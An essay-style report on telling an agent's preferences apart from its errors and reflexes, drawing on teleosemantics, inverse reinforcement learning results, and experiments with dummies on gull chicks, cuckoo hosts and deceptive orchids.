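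Paul Pietroski invented an animal, the kimu, to show how odd the results of a theory like Ruth Millikan's can be. Kimu were colour-blind until a mutation gave some of them a brain state that red things trigger. They enjoy it, so they climb the nearest hill each morning to see the red sunrise. This keeps them away from predators called snorf, which hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads for that reason alone. If someone plants a red flag among a crowd of snorf, the kimu will eagerly approach it. On Millikan's theory, the brain state represents something like "fewer snorf this way", so the kimu are mistaken about the flag. Millikan accepts this result. On Neander's theory, the brain state represents red, and the kimu have found what they were looking for. Like a superstimulus, the flag provides the cue without the benefit, and the two theories differ on whether the kimu have misread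 it.

Separating the three questions from the start of the report resolves part of this disagreement. Millikan's answer mainly concerns what selection favoured, and Neander's what the detector tracks. Neither establishes what the animal pursues. A frog whose eye represents small, dark, moving things might still want food and treat such things as a sign of it.

Allen argues that the choice between theories should depend on what scientists want to explain. For example, chickens give an alarm call for hawks only when other chickens that might benefit are nearby, but ethologists translate the call as "avian predator present", without mentioning the other chickens. Allen doubts that any scientific controversy depends on the right translation of a frog's signal. Artiga, in *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, takes the problem more seriously and says that none of the many proposed solutions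 has won general acceptance. But he treats the pellet as a separate worry. There were no pellets while the detector was evolving, so asking why a signal means "mosquito" and not "mosquito or pellet" is like asking why it doesn't mean "mosquito or flying pig".

If function comes from history, examining the frog alone can't settle whether it has made an error. Philosophers illustrate this with a creature that forms by chance in a swamp, physically identical to a living person but with no ancestors or past. It would behave just as the person does, but according to teleological theories its brain states represent nothing, so it can't be mistaken about anything. Likewise, a frog formed this way would snap at pellets exactly as an ordinary frog does, but it wouldn't be making an error.

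### Many rewards fit one behaviour

We could instead set representation aside and use the frog's behaviour to work out what it wants. Computer scientists call the general problem inverse reinforcement learning. The task is to infer a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation, from observed behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with the reward function and searches for behaviour that earns a lot of reward.

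Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, showed that many reward functions usually make the same behaviour optimal. A reward of zero for everything makes any behaviour optimal, because all actions are then equally good. They suggested choosing a reward function under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by as much as possible. This rules out the all-zero reward, but it still assumes that the agent is good at getting what it wants.

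Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, dropped that assumption. They describe an agent by two things, a reward function R and a planner p, which turns a reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all of the agent's competence, biases and confusion. An observer sees only the result, the behaviour π, where

p(R) = π

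Suppose a pellet flies past a frog, which can snap or ignore it, and the frog snaps. At least three accounts fit:

| Account | Reward for snapping | Reward for ignoring | How the planner chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 1 | 0 | takes the action with the highest reward |
| Anti-rational | −1 | 0 | takes the action with the lowest reward |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | snaps, whatever the rewards are |

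The rational frog likes snapping at pellets. The anti-rational frog hates snapping at them and reliably does what it hates. The indifferent frog has no preference, and its planner is a reflex.

A fourth account treats the response as an error. Suppose swallowing food is worth 1 to the frog, swallowing a pellet −1, and ignoring the object 0. The frog's detector puts the chance that the object is food at 95%. Snapping then has an expected reward of 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−1) = 0.90, which is more than 0, so the frog snaps. It does so even though it dislikes pellets, and the mistake is in its planner.

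Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner connects the two. The proof takes one line. Let the planner produce the observed behaviour no matter what reward function it receives. The anti-rational account works just as generally. If −p is the planner that treats every reward function as its opposite, then

(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π

Watching the frog for longer doesn't settle what it wants. Suppose it starts to leave pellets alone after a few bad meals. That is consistent with a frog that wants food and has learned from experience, but equally consistent with one that hates food, loves pellets and has become better at acting against its own preferences. Any experimental result that fits the first explanation will also fit the second.

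The second frog can't be rejected as needlessly complicated, because its description is the same as the first frog's with two minus signs added. The indifferent account is even simpler, since it lists what the frog does and adds almost nothing. A realistic account of an agent's wants and biases has to be longer. For example, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changes how much people will pay for goods, and a full account would have to include the size of the effect, which goods it applies to, and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Choosing the simplest account therefore tends to favour the wrong ones. The case for this last step is an argument, not a proof, because nobody has a formal definition of a reasonable account.

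### What would settle it

People often agree about what someone else wants. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", which are beliefs about what agents tend to want and what counts as roughly rational. People can't get these assumptions from observation alone.

Three such assumptions would help a lot in interpreting the frog's behaviour. We could assume that the frog is roughly competent, so that it tends to get more of what it wants than it would by acting at random. This rules out the anti-rational frog. We could also assume that a frog that wants something will change its behaviour when the old behaviour stops producing it. If the frog does adapt, that counts against its being indifferent. Finally, we could assume that eating a pellet teaches the frog about pellets without changing what it wants. Then a frog that stops snapping was making an error,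 while one that keeps snapping and makes new efforts to get pellets likes them.

Stronger assumptions can give exact answers. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch study agents that earn a small bonus for being unpredictable, so they choose better actions more often but don't always choose the best one. The odds of their choosing one action over another then show how much better it is. Suppose action A has an immediate advantage a over action B, and a further advantage b one step later. The agent multiplies the later advantage by its discount factor γ, which is below 1 if it is impatient. The total advantage is

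D = a + γb

If γ is 0.9 and we find from the agent's choices that D is 2.0, then a could be 2 and b could be 0, or a could be 1.1 and b could be 1, among many other combinations. If we also observe an agent with the same rewards but a γ of 0.5, and find that D is 1.6, only a = 1.1 and b = 1 fit both observations. Cao and colleagues prove that observations under two discount factors, or in two sufficiently different environments, can similarly recover the reward in much more complicated problems.

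The method relies on knowing how the agent turns rewards into choices. If the agent were anti-rational, the same calculation would give a and b the wrong signs. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out how far an agent can depart from the standard models of behaviour before the inferred reward becomes wrong. They consider it practically impossible for a simple model to fully capture how human preferences relate to behaviour.

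These results describe only behaviour. Researchers can also examine the mechanism in animals, and even more so in neural networks. If the path from a frog's eye to its tongue were direct, with nothing along it that compares outcomes, the indifferent account would be much more plausible. This still assumes that wanting something requires such a comparison, but most people would accept that more easily than the idea that a frog wants to be miserable.

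### Five tests

Every experiment requires assumptions of this sort, but some require only modest ones. The five tests below compare the preference, error and reflex readings, and the table lists what each reading predicts in a clear case.

| Test | Preference | Error | Reflex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement: do independent measures agree? | yes | only if they share the faulty detector | only the triggered movement appears |
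| Ordering: does the response also rank natural inputs? | yes | yes | often |
| Cost: does the system work or pay to get the stimulus? | yes, by new routes if necessary | yes, until it finds out | no |
| Knowledge: does the response survive learning what the stimulus is? | yes | no | yes |
| Intervention: what happens if we correct the detector? | the system seeks the stimulus by other means | it stops, and its other choices stay the same | the movement stops |

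The cost and knowledge tests work best together because a reflex should fail the first and an error should fail the second. A response that passes both is good evidence of a preference, although either test can give a wrong result.

Checking whether different measures agree can show that a response belongs to only one part of a system. With Franklin and colleagues' resin beetles, for example, a count of arrivals alone would have suggested that males look for gloss in a mate.

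Agreement between measures is weaker evidence if they all depend on the same detector. Suppose three measures all favour the superstimulus, and each result is twice as likely on the preference reading as on the error reading. If the measures are independent, together they favour preference by 2 × 2 × 2, or eight to one. If all three repeat the output of one detector, the second and third add nothing, and the odds are still two to one. When a frog turns towards a pellet, leaps at it and snaps, we have three measures of one signal from the eye. Whether it eats such a pellet again after tasting one would be better evidence, since taste doesn't depend on the eye.

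Disagreement between measures is also hard to interpret. The system may have no single preference, or one of the measures may just be bad.

**Ordering.** A response that peaks for a strange input may be unrelated to how the system treats ordinary ones. If the response also ranks ordinary inputs in the order the system chooses them, it is probably related to those choices. For example, the cichlids' preference for larger shells held within the natural range and extended to the largest replica. Researchers can similarly check the utilities they fit to language models' choices against choices between everyday outcomes.

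Failing the ordering test is more informative than passing it. A detector that evolution or training has tuned on natural inputs will usually rank those inputs well but can still be badly wrong about others. The test can therefore show that a response matters to the system, but not that the system values the superstimulus.

Enduring harm once to reach a stimulus is weak evidence of a preference, as the beetle bitten by ants showed. A better test checks whether the system takes less of the stimulus when getting it becomes harder or more harmful, and whether it finds another route when the usual one is blocked. Dretske's requirement that a creature be able to learn new ways of detecting a thing has a similar aim. The bacterium has only one way to respond to a magnet, and it will follow the magnet to its death without wanting to go anywhere.

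Working for something doesn't rule out error, though. People cross a city to buy a watch they don't know is fake. Failing to work for a stimulus doesn't show indifference either, because the system may be unable to do the work or may not have discovered that the work leads to the stimulus.

**Knowledge.** If the buyer loses interest when she learns the watch is a fake, she wanted a real one, but if she still wears it happily, she may have wanted something that looked expensive. Of the five tests, this one separates preference from error most directly. Allen notes that some researchers who study chimpanzee communication use the same test to decide whether a signal means anything to the animal: they check whether it learns from its mistakes. For the kimu, the test would be to let them see what snorf do and then put the red flag back.

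The test can mislead in both directions. A response may survive because the knowledge never reaches the detector. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, arrowheads make two equal lines seem different in length, and the lines still seem different after you measure them. A frog may never connect an uncomfortable stomach with a pellet it ate an hour ago, and a language model may not believe a statement that a picture is only noise. In the other direction, a response may disappear because the lesson changed what the system wants. A person who gets food poisoning from oysters may never want them again, but liking them before wasn't a mistake. The test is more reliable if the lesson is purely informative and not unpleasant in itself.

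In an **intervention** test, a researcher changes the detector directly. Suppose we could stop pellets from triggering the frog's "food" signal and leave everything else alone. If the frog keeps eating flies but ignores pellets, its interest in pellets depended on that signal. If it starts looking for pellets by touch, it wants pellets. Such changes are much easier to make in a neural network than in a frog. In the CoinRun system, for example, researchers could replace the critic's estimates with random numbers after training, and the character would run exactly as before, because the trained policy doesn't use the critic to choose actions. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, makes a related distinction between valuing something and grading it highly.

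Interventions rarely affect only one part of a system. The frog with a damaged thalamus has probably lost something that normally keeps it from snapping at things that aren't prey. It snaps at its own legs without having acquired a preference for them. Changing a network's internal signals can also put the rest of the network into a state it never encountered in training, so what it does next may be an artefact of the intervention. Silencing a detector can hide a real preference, just as a blindfold would keep someone who loves paintings from choosing between them.

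### When knowing better isn't enough

Addiction fits neither the preference reading nor the error reading very well. A smoker spends effort and money on cigarettes, finds new places to buy them when the shop is shut, and knows exactly what they are. By the cost and knowledge tests, she has a preference for cigarettes. But she may also say she wishes she didn't smoke, and pay for help to stop. Her pursuit of cigarettes then conflicts with her considered preference, meaning what she would choose after thinking it over calmly.

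Some economic models treat each choice as revealing what a person truly wants, an approach known as revealed preference. Lehman (2023) points out in *Machine Love* that this makes addiction impossible by definition. He argues that the approach breaks down as companies get better at engineering superstimuli, such as endless social media feeds, and that recommendation systems built on it will reinforce habits whether or not people later approve of them.

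Lehman built a small simulated world to show how an agent can be strongly attracted to things that benefit it little. The agent moves around a grid looking for squares that satisfy its needs, including safety, companionship and esteem. Each square has a salience, which is how strongly it attracts the agent, and a replenishment rate, which is how fast it satisfies the need. In a supportive world, squares with higher salience also have higher replenishment rates. An adversarial world adds squares that strongly attract an agent seeking companionship but satisfy that need slowly.

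Suppose the agent needs 10 units of companionship. An ordinary square provides 5 units per step, so the agent leaves after two steps. A more salient square provides only 1 unit per step, so the agent stays for ten steps if nothing more urgent interrupts it. An observer who measures preference by time spent would conclude that the agent likes the second square five times as much, but the agent stays longer only because that square provides companionship more slowly. Since the agent follows a fixed rule that sends it to the most salient square it remembers, the example shows how such a measurement can fail, but not how often people behave this way.

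Addiction looks like an error when judged by the smoker's own considered preference. Her detector hasn't misclassified the cigarette, and what natural selection favoured is irrelevant. But we also have to infer her considered preference. She may want to stop and be unable to, or she may want to smoke and say otherwise because people expect it. Armstrong and Mindermann note that people's reports of their own values can change with something as trivial as the order of the questions. What she does when no cigarette is in reach may be better evidence. If she pays in advance for a clinic or asks a friend to hide the packet, she is working against the craving when it is weaker.

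## Experiments with dummies in animals

Animals can't tell researchers what they want, so researchers have only their behaviour to study. One of the main tools ethologists have used is the dummy, an object that copies only some features of a parent, mate, rival or egg. If an animal responds to a dummy that has a certain feature and ignores one that lacks it, the feature matters to the response.

The biologist Niko Tinbergen reviewed the early experiments in *Social Releasers and the Experimental Method Required for Their Study* (1948). Male three-spined sticklebacks, small fish that turn red underneath in spring, attacked crude models with red bellies but largely ignored realistic ones without red. Robins holding a territory attacked a tuft of red breast feathers but ignored a complete stuffed young robin, whose breast was still brown. Tinbergen called features such as this red colouring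 "sign stimuli". He argued that each inborn response has its own mechanism in the nervous system, which reacts to only a few signs out of everything the animal can see.

Tinbergen also found that the same fish model could provoke either a fight or courtship. A male attacked the model when it was held head down, like a threatening male, but tried to lead it to his nest when it was held head up, like a female full of eggs. This is consistent with a reflex that depends on posture, but also with the male using posture to judge whether a stranger is a rival or a mate.

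### The red patch

An adult herring gull has a yellow bill with a red patch on the lower half. Chicks peck at the patch, and the parent regurgitates food. In 1937 the ornithologist Goethe offered newly hatched chicks two stuffed gull heads, one of them with the patch painted over in yellow. According to Tinbergen, two chicks that Goethe had taken from a nest soon after hatching pecked 66 times at the head with the red patch and 26 times at the other. Two incubator chicks that had never seen a parent also favoured the red patch. Goethe also saw chicks peck at cherries and red rubber soles.

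Tinbergen followed this up with cardboard heads whose bills had patches of different colours in different places. Textbooks simplified the result. Macmillan's *Ethologists focused on the behavior of animals in their natural environment*, for example, calls the red dot "necessary" for pecking, but the 26 pecks at Goethe's all-yellow bill had already contradicted this.

When Tinbergen moved from Leiden to Oxford, he left behind his field notes, data sheets and models. Machteld (2013), a former doctoral student of the Leiden biologist Carel ten Cate, recounts that ten Cate studied this material and noticed that the data sheets and the publications disagreed. In the original experiment, the chicks had pecked more at a bill with a black patch than at one with a red patch. Tinbergen later attributed this to having shown the red-patched head more often than any other, and he adjusted his figures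 to allow for it. In later accounts he described an experiment he had never carried out, in which every head appeared equally often.

Ten Cate's history of the study, whose abstract Machteld reprints, traces how each retelling moved further from the data and discusses whether Tinbergen's expectations biased him. Talpa's *The red spot* quotes the journalist John Whitfield, who compared the work to an anecdote that grew more legendary each time its author told it.

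Tinbergen's guess about the flaw turned out to be right. Ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues tested it in *Tinbergen revisited* (2009), using replicas of the heads. The red-patched head was again not the favourite when they showed it more often than the others, as Tinbergen had. It came first when they showed all the heads equally often, while the order of the other heads stayed the same. The extra showings had reduced the chicks' interest in the red-patched head more than their interest in the others.

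Herring gull chicks favour a red patch, but the preference is fragile. The chicks responded less to the cardboard head they were shown most often. They may have been learning that it brought no food. The decline could also be habituation, the fading of a response with repetition, which occurs in reflexes too.

### A rod that beats a head

Tinbergen and A. C. Perdeck reported the gull chick superstimulus in a 1950 paper. They altered one feature of the model head at a time and found that some changes, such as a longer and narrower bill, increased pecking. Chicks responded most strongly to a long, thin red rod with three white rings near its pointed tip, which looked quite unlike a head. Ten Cate's corrections concern the coloured patches, not the rod. But Ross-Smith (2009), in *Pecking Response in Lesser Black-backed Gull Chicks Larus fuscus*, points out that Tinbergen and Perdeck did not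 statistically test the rod's advantage.

A long, thin bill does not have the same effect in every gull species. In *Pecking of Laughing Gull Chicks at Models of the Parental Head*, Hailman (1962) held flat cardboard heads in front of chicks for a minute each. A complete head drew 19.2 pecks on average, a bill without a head 7.1, and a head without a bill 1.1. In a second series, the normal bill drew 26.8 pecks and an extremely long, thin one 20.7. With only nine chicks, that difference could be due to chance, but the long bill was clearly not a superstimulus. Hailman warns that comparisons between species are tentative because the methods and the ages of the chicks differed.

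The chicks pecked at the tip of a normal bill, but on the long bill they pecked both at the tip and about halfway along. Hailman suggests that chicks aim both for the tip and for a certain distance from the head. On a real bill these are the same place, so nobody could have distinguished the two rules by watching a chick with its parent.

Hailman's third series shows that peck counts can be a poor measure of what an animal wants. Chicks pecked at a detailed model of a laughing gull's head 23.3 times a minute, but only 1.9 times a minute when the same head had white "food" in its bill. The low rate seems to reflect fear of the model rather than a lack of interest in food, since the chicks often turned away and tried to hide in a corner of the box.

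The chicks also pecked far less at a model herring gull (5.9 pecks a minute) than at a model of their own species. They ranged in age from newly hatched to growing flight feathers, so many had already met their parents. Hailman later argued in *How an Instinct is Learned* (1969) that the feeding response is not fully developed at birth and that experience strongly affects how it develops. If so, the dummy an older chick prefers partly reflects what its parents looked like.

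### Bill, worm or accident

Ross-Smith spent several breeding seasons on Flat Holm, an island in the Bristol Channel, trying to find out why the rod works. She studied lesser black-backed gulls, which are close relatives of herring gulls and have the same red patch, and compared three explanations.

Tinbergen and Perdeck had proposed that the rod resembles a parent's bill as a newly hatched chick first sees it. From below, the bill looks narrow and the patch looks like a long red streak. On this account, a version of the error reading, the chick mistakes the rod for a bill. The second explanation is that the rod looks like food. Gulls often switch to worms and small fish when they feed young chicks, and a worm is thin, ringed and sometimes reddish. A chick that pecks at the rod may be mistaking it for a worm, or it may just like stripes, a preference that normally leads it to worms.

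The neuroscientist V. S. Ramachandran suggested that the response is an accident of the chick's wiring and has no function. That would explain where the response came from but not what the chick is after, because an accidental bias could produce a liking, a mistake or a reflex.

To test the first explanation, Ross-Smith hatched 31 chicks in an incubator, so they had never seen a parent, and showed each one three objects for 30 seconds. The rod drew 21.7 pecks, a card model of a head in profile 17.1, and a card model of a head seen from below 16.2. The rod drew 27% more pecks than the profile, a statistically reliable difference, but the two heads did not differ reliably. If chicks pecked at the rod because it resembled a bill seen from below, the head seen from below should have drawn more pecks than the profile. The rod's lead also grew with the chicks' age, although Tinbergen and Perdeck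 had thought the response was useful only for the first feed.

A flat card may be a poor imitation of the view from under a parent, so this does not rule out Tinbergen and Perdeck's idea. Chicks' accuracy slightly favours it, since they aimed 11% of their pecks away from the red patch on the view from below, compared with 19% on the profile.

Ross-Smith then tested the effects of the rod's four features. In one experiment she gave a plain model head one feature at a time. In another she built heads with three of the features, leaving out a different one each time. Each experiment used 22 incubator-hatched chicks, and the figures are average pecks in 30 seconds.

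| Feature | Plain head with this feature added | Head with the other three features |
|---|---|---|
| White stripes | 17.1 | 14.1 |
| Red bill | 13.9 | 17.6 |
| Extra length | 11.1 | 18.9 |
| Thinness | 10.5 | 22.3 |
| *Plain head, for comparison* | 10.4 | 20.1 |
| *Rod, for comparison* | 20.9 | 22.0 |

The stripes had the largest effect, although no gull of this group has white stripes on its bill. In the first experiment the effects roughly added up. Stripes added 6.7 pecks, red 3.5, length 0.6 and thinness 0.1, for a total of 10.9, and the rod, which has all four features, gained 10.5. Ethologists call this heterogeneous summation. It suggests that each feature adds separately to the chick's response, and that the chick has no picture of an ideal object to compare with what it sees. Each pixel contributed in much the same way to the weighted sums in the earlier section on why superstimuli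 exist.

In the second experiment, however, the plain head drew almost twice as many pecks as in the first, although it was the same kind of card model, and the rod no longer beat it reliably. A long, thin, red bill without stripes did significantly worse than the plain head, even though none of those three features had reduced pecking when Ross-Smith added it alone. She suggests that seeing so many models with features of the rod roused the chicks and made them peck harder at everything. That would explain the high count for the plain head, but not why it overtook the long red bill. As with ten Cate's red patches, the ranking of the dummies depended partly on which others the chick had seen.

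Exaggerating a feature did not always strengthen the response. Ross-Smith tested 54 chicks with rods 1 to 12 millimetres thick, and they pecked most at thicknesses between 3 and 4.5 milletres. When she offered ten chicks a choice between a plain red strip and one with three 3-millimetre white stripes, they pecked the striped one 16.3 times on average and the plain one 1.4 times. But they did not consistently prefer a strip with stripes along its whole length to one with just three.

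### What the chicks ate

If the rod looks like food, chicks should also favour food that looks like the rod. Ross-Smith offered more than 60 chicks three pairs of items on a two-pronged fork: plain chicken or chicken striped with red colouring, smooth or ridged pasta, and plain chicken or a piece of earthworm. The chicks aimed 119 of their 180 first pecks at the striped, ridged or segmented item. They came from nests, so a few may have eaten worms before, although they appeared to be very young.

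She then let 64 chicks loose on a piece of sacking with six discs of chicken, six thin strips of chicken and six lengths of worm. The discs were about the size of the red patch on a parent's bill.

| Item | Share of the first six pecks | Share of pecked items that the chicks ate |
|---|---|---|
| Discs | 42% | 39% |
| Worms | 34% | 71% |
| Strips | 24% | 37% |

The chicks pecked most at discs but ate mostly worms. Those that ate the most also pecked mostly at worms, while the others pecked mostly at discs. Ross-Smith infers that hungry chicks look for worms and that less hungry ones peck at whatever resembles the patch. This is the best evidence in her thesis about what chicks seek, because pecking could get them food in this test but not in the tests with rods and cardboard.

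The link from worms back to the rod is weaker. The chicks avoided strips of chicken, which are long and thin. In another experiment, Ross-Smith held tinned pasta in front of 34 chicks. Of these, 32 ate macaroni and 32 ate spaghetti hoops, but only 16 ate even a centimetre of ordinary spaghetti. Most of the others showed no interest in it. Spaghetti in tomato sauce is long, thin and reddish like the rod, so if the rod does look like food to a chick, nearly all of the resemblance must come from the stripes.

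Ross-Smith concludes that the chicks probably have inborn food preferences, but she could not establish a connection between these and their response to the rod. She also could not exclude Ramachandran's suggestion that the response is an accident, which her experiments were not designed to test. She proposes comparing many species of gull, because an identical response in all of them would point to an accident, and differences between them to selection. The comparison might be inconclusive, since species that all feed worms to their young could share a response to stripes for that reason. But comparing species has already produced evidence against the bill explanation, since chicks of black-headed, laughing and ring-billed gulls also show supernormal pecking even though their parents have no red patch.

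### Eggs and butterflies

A hungry or lively chick pecks more at everything, which makes peck counts noisy. Experimenters can avoid this by offering two dummies at once, because the animal's mood then affects both alike. Gerard Baerends, a pupil of Tinbergen, used pairs of dummies to study how herring gulls recognize their eggs. Gulls retrieve eggs that have rolled out of the nest. Tinbergen had already noted that they will try to incubate objects of very different sizes and colours, as long as the objects are rounded.

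Baerends painted about 200 false eggs with different patterns for his work in a gull colony on the Dutch island of Terschelling, and he also made glass, square and giant eggs (University of Groningen, *Baerends' eggs*). Ruwet (1999), in *L'univers du goéland argenté (Larus argentatus)*, considers the resulting studies a milestone in ethology, largely because of their strict choice tests. Baerends and his colleague Rudolf Drent published the results on egg features in 1982. Ross-Smith cites these results among the evidence that incubating gulls respond supernormally to particular egg sizes and colours.

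Offering an animal two dummies at once can show how it trades one feature off against another. If a gull prefers a speckled egg to a plain one of the same size, the experimenter can enlarge the plain egg until the bird switches, and so measure how much extra size makes up for the missing speckles. But the bird has to choose one of the eggs, so the test cannot show whether it would have preferred neither. A gull may also retrieve one egg first only because it is easier to see.

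In 1958 the German zoologist Dietrich Magnus varied movement instead of shape. Males of the silver-washed fritillary, an orange butterfly, respond to the flashing pattern that a female's wings make as she flies. Ross-Smith, relying on a later review, reports that males responded supernormally when Magnus made the pattern flash faster. A flying female combines flashes, colour, size and scent, so only an artificial model could show that faster flashes were enough to strengthen the response. The experiment could not show whether the males wanted the faster flashes themselves or took them as a sign of a female.

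### How the dummies fare on the five tests

None of the gull experiments made the chick work for the dummy. The experimenter held it close in front of the chick's bill for 30 seconds or a minute. Pecking takes energy, but the number of pecks is the response being measured, so it cannot also serve as the effort required to reach the dummy. Experimenters could test how hard chicks will work by putting the rod behind a low barrier and checking whether chicks that had learned the way round went further for it than for a head.

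These experiments also lack **intervention** on the mechanism that produced the animal's response. Experimenters changed only what the animal saw. In one case that Tinbergen describes, the biologist G. K. Noble glued black feathers to the face of a female flicker, a kind of woodpecker, to imitate the male's "moustache". Her mate attacked her, then accepted her again when Noble removed the feathers. This establishes that the moustache matters, but Noble did not alter the mechanism by which the male detects it.

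Researchers have partly run the ordering test. *Begging response of gull chicks to the red spot* reports that the size of the red patch on a dummy head, varied across its natural range, strongly affected how much chicks begged. The response to red patches is therefore relevant to real parents, not just to odd objects. In *The Pecking Response of Young Arctic Terns Sterna macrura*, chicks pecked less at a plain red beak, which their parents have in the breeding season, than at a red beak with a black tip, which adults have in winter. So chicks can rank natural stimuli in an order that doesn't obviously help them get fed.

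Besides the difference between pecking and eating, gull chicks' calls also bear on **agreement**. Conover and Miller found in 1981 that chicks peeped at models that looked like real heads but stayed fairly quiet in front of rods, although they pecked at the rods vigorously. Ross-Smith explains that Conover and Miller took this to mean that the chicks saw the rods as food and not as a parent's bill. It could equally mean that the rods triggered only pecking, as the reflex reading predicts.

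The knowledge test has produced only hints for gulls. Some of Ross-Smith's chicks came from nests, and she used their weight as a rough guide to age and experience. Heavier chicks pecked less at flat card heads, perhaps because they had learned what a parent looks like, but they did not peck less at rods. If chicks mistook the rod for a parent's bill, knowing their parents better should have made the rod less attractive too. However, heavier chicks also pecked more at solid models and real heads, so the rods, which were painted knitting needles, may have stayed attractive because they were solid.

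Experiments on other animals give clearer results. Tinbergen describes a male cichlid fish that grew up alone and courted a silvery ball, while males with normal experience never courted any model, however lifelike. In shell parakeets, the skin above the beak is blue in males and brown in females, and males attack an unfamiliar female if someone paints that skin blue. But a male recognizes his own painted mate as soon as he hears her voice. The error reading predicts this, whereas a voice would not affect a reflex that depended on colour alone.

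Nobody seems to have given gull chicks a comparable chance to correct themselves. An experimenter could let a chick peck at a rod that never produces food and a plain head that always does, and then offer both. A chick that wants food and had mistaken the rod for a food source should switch to the head. If it kept pecking at the rod, the preference and reflex explanations would both still be possible, and the barrier experiment would help to distinguish them.

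## Animals and plants that exploit the perception of others

Gull chicks encounter striped red rods only in experiments. But some animals and plants get food, mates or pollination through signals that affect others in a similar way, and natural selection shapes these signals instead of an experimenter. For example, if cuckoo chicks that call faster get more food, faster calling spreads.

Biologists call the animal that responds to a signal the receiver. A sensory bias is a tendency to respond to certain signals because of how the receiver's senses already work. *The evolution of preference strength under sensory bias* (Frame and Servedio, 2012) describes two possible origins for these biases. Some evolved because they helped animals find food or avoid predators. Others are "hidden preferences", by-products of an animal's physiology that have no effect until a signal happens to fit them. A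 sensory trap is a signal, usually used in courtship, that mimics something the receiver responds to for another reason. For example, male lyrebirds imitate alarm calls during courtship, which keeps females from leaving.

Natural selection favours a stronger signal only while the signaller gains from it, a limit that experimenters don't face. The signals we find in nature may therefore not be the ones that would draw the strongest response.

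### Begging cuckoos

The common cuckoo lays its eggs in the nests of smaller birds, such as reed warblers. Within hours of hatching, the cuckoo chick pushes the other eggs and chicks out of the nest. Its hosts feed it for about 20 days in the nest and for two more weeks after it leaves, although it grows to six times their weight. *The red gape of the nestling cuckoo* (Noble, Davies and colleagues, 1999) reports that robins, dunnocks and reed warblers gave their own nestlings no extra food when the nestlings' mouths were reddened. Many people had supposed that hosts could not resist the cuckoo chick's bright red mouth.

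The cuckoo's call matters more. A lone reed warbler chick calls about 0.3 times a second, a whole brood about 3.6 times, and a single cuckoo chick 5.6 times. *Cuckoos and cowbirds versus hosts* (Davies, 1999) describes a playback experiment in which Davies and his colleagues gave reed warblers a single blackbird or song thrush chick that weighed as much as a cuckoo. The warblers fed it less than they would a cuckoo, but they fed it as much when a loudspeaker beside it played the calls of a cuckoo or a reed warbler brood. To check that the warblers were not simply responding to extra noise, the researchers also played recordings at nests with ordinary broods. The calls of a cuckoo or a brood increased feeding there, but those of one warbler chick made no difference.

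*Signals of need in parent-offspring communication and their exploitation* (Kilner, Noble and Davies, 1999) explains why the cuckoo needs such a call. Reed warblers judge how much food to bring from both what they see and what they hear, which together indicate the chicks' needs better than either alone. A cuckoo chick shows its hosts only one open mouth, so it compensates by calling more. Rebecca Kilner told Hari Sridhar in *Revisiting Kilner et al. 1999* (2017) that the chick of Horsfield's hawk-cuckoo compensates visually instead, by displaying bare patches of skin on its wings that look like extra mouths.

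The common cuckoo chick's begging call is exaggerated, but it barely counts as a superstimulus, because the chick gets only about as much food as an average brood of warblers. The hosts can work harder for a while, as they do when researchers add chicks to a brood. Davies suggests that a cuckoo may not benefit from pushing them to a rate they cannot sustain.

Under the error interpretation, the warblers want to feed a hungry brood but overestimate how hungry it is. The playback results fit this interpretation well. But the experimenters gave the warblers no way to find out that the extra calls came from a loudspeaker, so the results also fit a reflex in which more calling produces more feeding trips.

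### Swallows that fed less

Cuckoo calls can also reduce parental care. Tian, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Supernormal Stimulus Begging Calls of Brood‐Parasitic Nestlings Depress the Parental Care*, played them to barn swallows in north-eastern China, where cuckoos mostly lay in the nests of oriental reed warblers and only occasionally in those of swallows. They fixed a speaker within 30 centimetres of each nest and filmed the parents for an hour at a time. The speaker was silent for the first hour. In the other hours it played, in random order, the calls of either swallow chicks or cuckoo chicks that reed warblers had raised. In 2023 the researchers added the calls of a cuckoo that swallows had raised. They tested 17 nests in 2019, 28 in 2021 and up to 48 in 2023.

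Males made fewer feeding visits during both kinds of cuckoo call than during silence or swallow calls, while females did so only during the calls of warbler-raised cuckoos. Tian and colleagues had expected the cuckoo calls to increase feeding.

Each comparison has a weakness. The silent hour always came first, so the parents might have fed less afterwards for some other reason. The swallow and cuckoo calls were played in random order, but the swallow calls were louder, at about 66 decibels against 62 and 59 for the cuckoo calls. All the calls of swallow-raised cuckoos came from one chick, recorded on a phone. The swallow calls also had no consistent effect. Females fed about as often during them as during silence, and the males' response differed reliably from silence only when the researchers combined all three years. If extra begging by their own species doesn't reliably change how often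 swallows feed their chicks, a drop in feeding during cuckoo calls may mean only that a strange noise near the nest deterred them.

Tian and colleagues conclude that the cuckoo's call suits its regular hosts and does not work on birds in general. But they cite a study in which red-winged blackbirds, an American species that common cuckoos do not parasitize, brought more food when they heard cuckoo calls. So a call can work on birds with no history of hearing it.

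They also suggest that male swallows may recognize the calls as foreign. This is possible in principle, because Butchart, Kilner and colleagues (2003) found that the structure of chicks' notes differed between four host species, while cuckoos used the same kind of note whichever host raised them. A parent that listened to the structure of the notes as well as their rate could tell a cuckoo from its own young. If swallows do this, then not every small bird has to make the reed warbler's error.

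### Orchids and glowing lures

*Ophrys* orchids in Europe and *Chiloglottis* orchids in Australia offer no nectar, but attract male insects with scents that closely match the sex pheromones of particular bees or wasps. A male lands on the flower, tries to mate with it and leaves with pollen stuck to his body, which he delivers when another flower fools him. Males often learn to avoid the place where they met a flower, but respond again to one somewhere else. This suggests that the flower did not give them what they sought, as the error reading predicts. However, they seem to learn where the false female is rather than how to tell her from a real one. A male might also have reason to leave a spot after a real mating, so avoidance alone does not prove that the flower disappointed him.

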